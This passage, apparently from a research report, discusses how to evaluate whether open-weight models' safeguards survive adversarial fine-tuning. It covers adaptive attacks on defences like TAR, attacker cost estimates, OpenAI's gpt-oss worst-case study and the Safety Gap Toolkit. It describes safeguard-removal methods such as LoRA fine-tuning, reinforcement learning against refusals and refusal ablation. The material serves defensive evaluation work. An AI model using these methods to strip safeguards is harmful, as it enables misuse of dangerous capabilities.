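Qi and colleagues also ask testers to design "adaptive" attacks around the way a particular defence works, because running standard software for longer is no substitute. They found TAR's weakness by noticing that its gradients were large early in training and then starting the training more gently. They compare the problem with research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), where other researchers repeatedly broke published defences over about a decade by making small changes to the attack.

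Evaluations should report both the average and the worst result. Qi and colleagues recommend emphasising the worst case for security, and they criticise how some averages count attacks. For example, TAR's average gave little weight to a LoRA attack that largely broke the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this failure, and Qi and colleagues reproduced it. Averaging within each family of attacks before averaging across families would reduce the problem. This method is inferred from Qi and colleagues' advice to account for clusters of similar attacks.

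General ability needs separate tests before and after the attack. Qi and colleagues recommend several measures of safety and usefulness, and TamperBench supports using more than one measure of harm. Across its attacks, changes in StrongREJECT scores had rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with changes in three other safety measures. The measures often moved together, but one could rise sharply while another barely changed.

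Finally, people outside the development team should choose some of the attacks after the developer has fixed the weights. This is an inference from the gap Casper and colleagues found between developers' claims and outside results. Developers will also learn which attacks a public benchmark uses, so its organisers would have to keep adding new ones or keep some secret.

### Time, tools and cost

How much of this protocol a developer needs depends on what they want to claim. Qi and colleagues argue for limited claims and use the ratings of burglary-resistant safes as a model. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

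A developer might claim that a language model resists full fine-tuning and LoRA for up to 500 steps, on three named datasets, within a stated range of learning rates. An outside team could test that claim and might refute it. "Tamper-resistant" on its own is too vague to test, and a reader may assume it covers attacks the developer never considered.

The comparison with safes is limited because a burglar has to open each safe separately and risks being caught, while someone who removes a model's safeguards can work in private for as long as they like, then publish the result for everyone to download. Fifteen minutes of resistance can give a guard time to reach a safe, but nobody can interrupt an attack on a downloaded model. The public can learn from a limited rating what the developer tested, but the rated resistance may still be far too low for the danger involved.

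TamperBench instead runs the same broad search against every defence. This makes comparisons fairer because developers can't choose the tests that suit them. But it includes only nine attacks, and Casper and colleagues warn that current evaluation toolkits still don't cover the full range of possible changes to a model. A developer could use a standard benchmark as the minimum and add attacks designed for the defence being tested.

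TAR's developers defend the more modest aim of making misuse harder. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may do this in some cases, even though they found that TAR and RepNoise don't hold against a determined attacker. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much added difficulty is useful, and to whom.

For an attacker who tries settings at random, the average cost of success is the cost of one run divided by the probability that it works:

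expected cost = c / p

If a run costs $20 and one setting in twenty works, an attacker would spend $400 on average to find one that works. A defence that blocks 95% of settings would therefore hardly stop anyone seriously planning a biological attack. It might stop most casual users, and it could protect a company that fine-tunes a model once and doesn't want to remove its safeguards.

For forty clean trials, where p is no higher than 7.2%, the same formula gives an average cost of at least about $280 for a random search, at the same price per run. That is all the test establishes about an attacker's costs, and a skilled attacker who doesn't search at random could pay less. The figure also leaves out the one-time cost of preparing harmful data.

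### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards and measuring how dangerous the resulting model is. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

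In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Since $1 million would pay for 50,000 of the $20 attacks discussed above, this attacker is far stronger than the attackers in most tests of defences.

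The team used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and general ability stayed about the same. They then trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, and compared them with other models, mainly OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

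The biology version did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four main biology tests and one point better on the fourth. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. It also averaged roughly three to five points more than a DeepSeek model with web access. Training for computer security made little difference. In simulated networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored 0% without hints.

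Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not greatly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, and it is useful evidence for that decision because it doesn't depend on any safeguard lasting.

Searching for a model's highest capability, like searching for its highest harmfulness, gives only a lower bound on what another team could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, that their tools were fairly simple, and that further training on the biology text OpenAI had filtered out might have helped more. Assuming a well-funded and skilled attacker makes the estimate more cautious, but doesn't make it an upper bound.

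Comparing each new release only with existing models can miss a gradual increase in risk, because each release may add little danger over the last while the total keeps growing. The researchers therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well. Their comparisons used models available in 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so a new release needs a new study.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper version of the same idea. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

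WMDP accuracy × share of dangerous requests answered

and calculate it before and after removing the safeguards. The difference is the "safety gap". Their main biology experiment used Llama models with between one billion and 405 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 51 harmful examples and, except for the largest, also tried refusal ablation, which edits the weights to remove a direction linked to refusals and needs no training.

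Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, but with their safeguards removed they answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed biology accuracy, which rose with size from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying those accuracies by a 95% answer rate would give scores of about 0.52 and 0.81. With the safeguards in place, most scores stayed below 0.05 whatever the size of the model. A developer who tested only the released versions would therefore miss almost all of the increase in danger as models get larger.

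The product is only a rough proxy. A model that answered every dangerous request but only guessed on the WMDP questions would score 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of them right. The questions are also mostly harmless, so a model could answer them well and still give poor help with a real weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the score too high.

Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while removing them by refusal ablation caused no noticeable loss. This difference did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy.

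A developer can assume that a defence will be removed, as long as the model turns out not to be very dangerous without it. If the model is dangerous, the developer has to keep the weights private, remove the capability or find a defence that lasts. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" level if progress continues, and that developers may then need approaches such as methods for preventing unwanted fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models with such defences, but their measure could be used to estimate how much of the gap a defence closes.

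### Official guidance

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers misuse of AI models more broadly. It is the second public draft of guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST, the US national standards agency. The guidelines are mainly for developers, but NIST added material for other organisations in the AI supply chain.

As the Federation of American Scientists noted, the first draft already warned that sharing a model's weights can greatly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. A developer can't repair or withdraw weights once they are public, which is a strong reason to finish outside testing before release.

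The consultation on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. The responses are still being processed, according to *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation.
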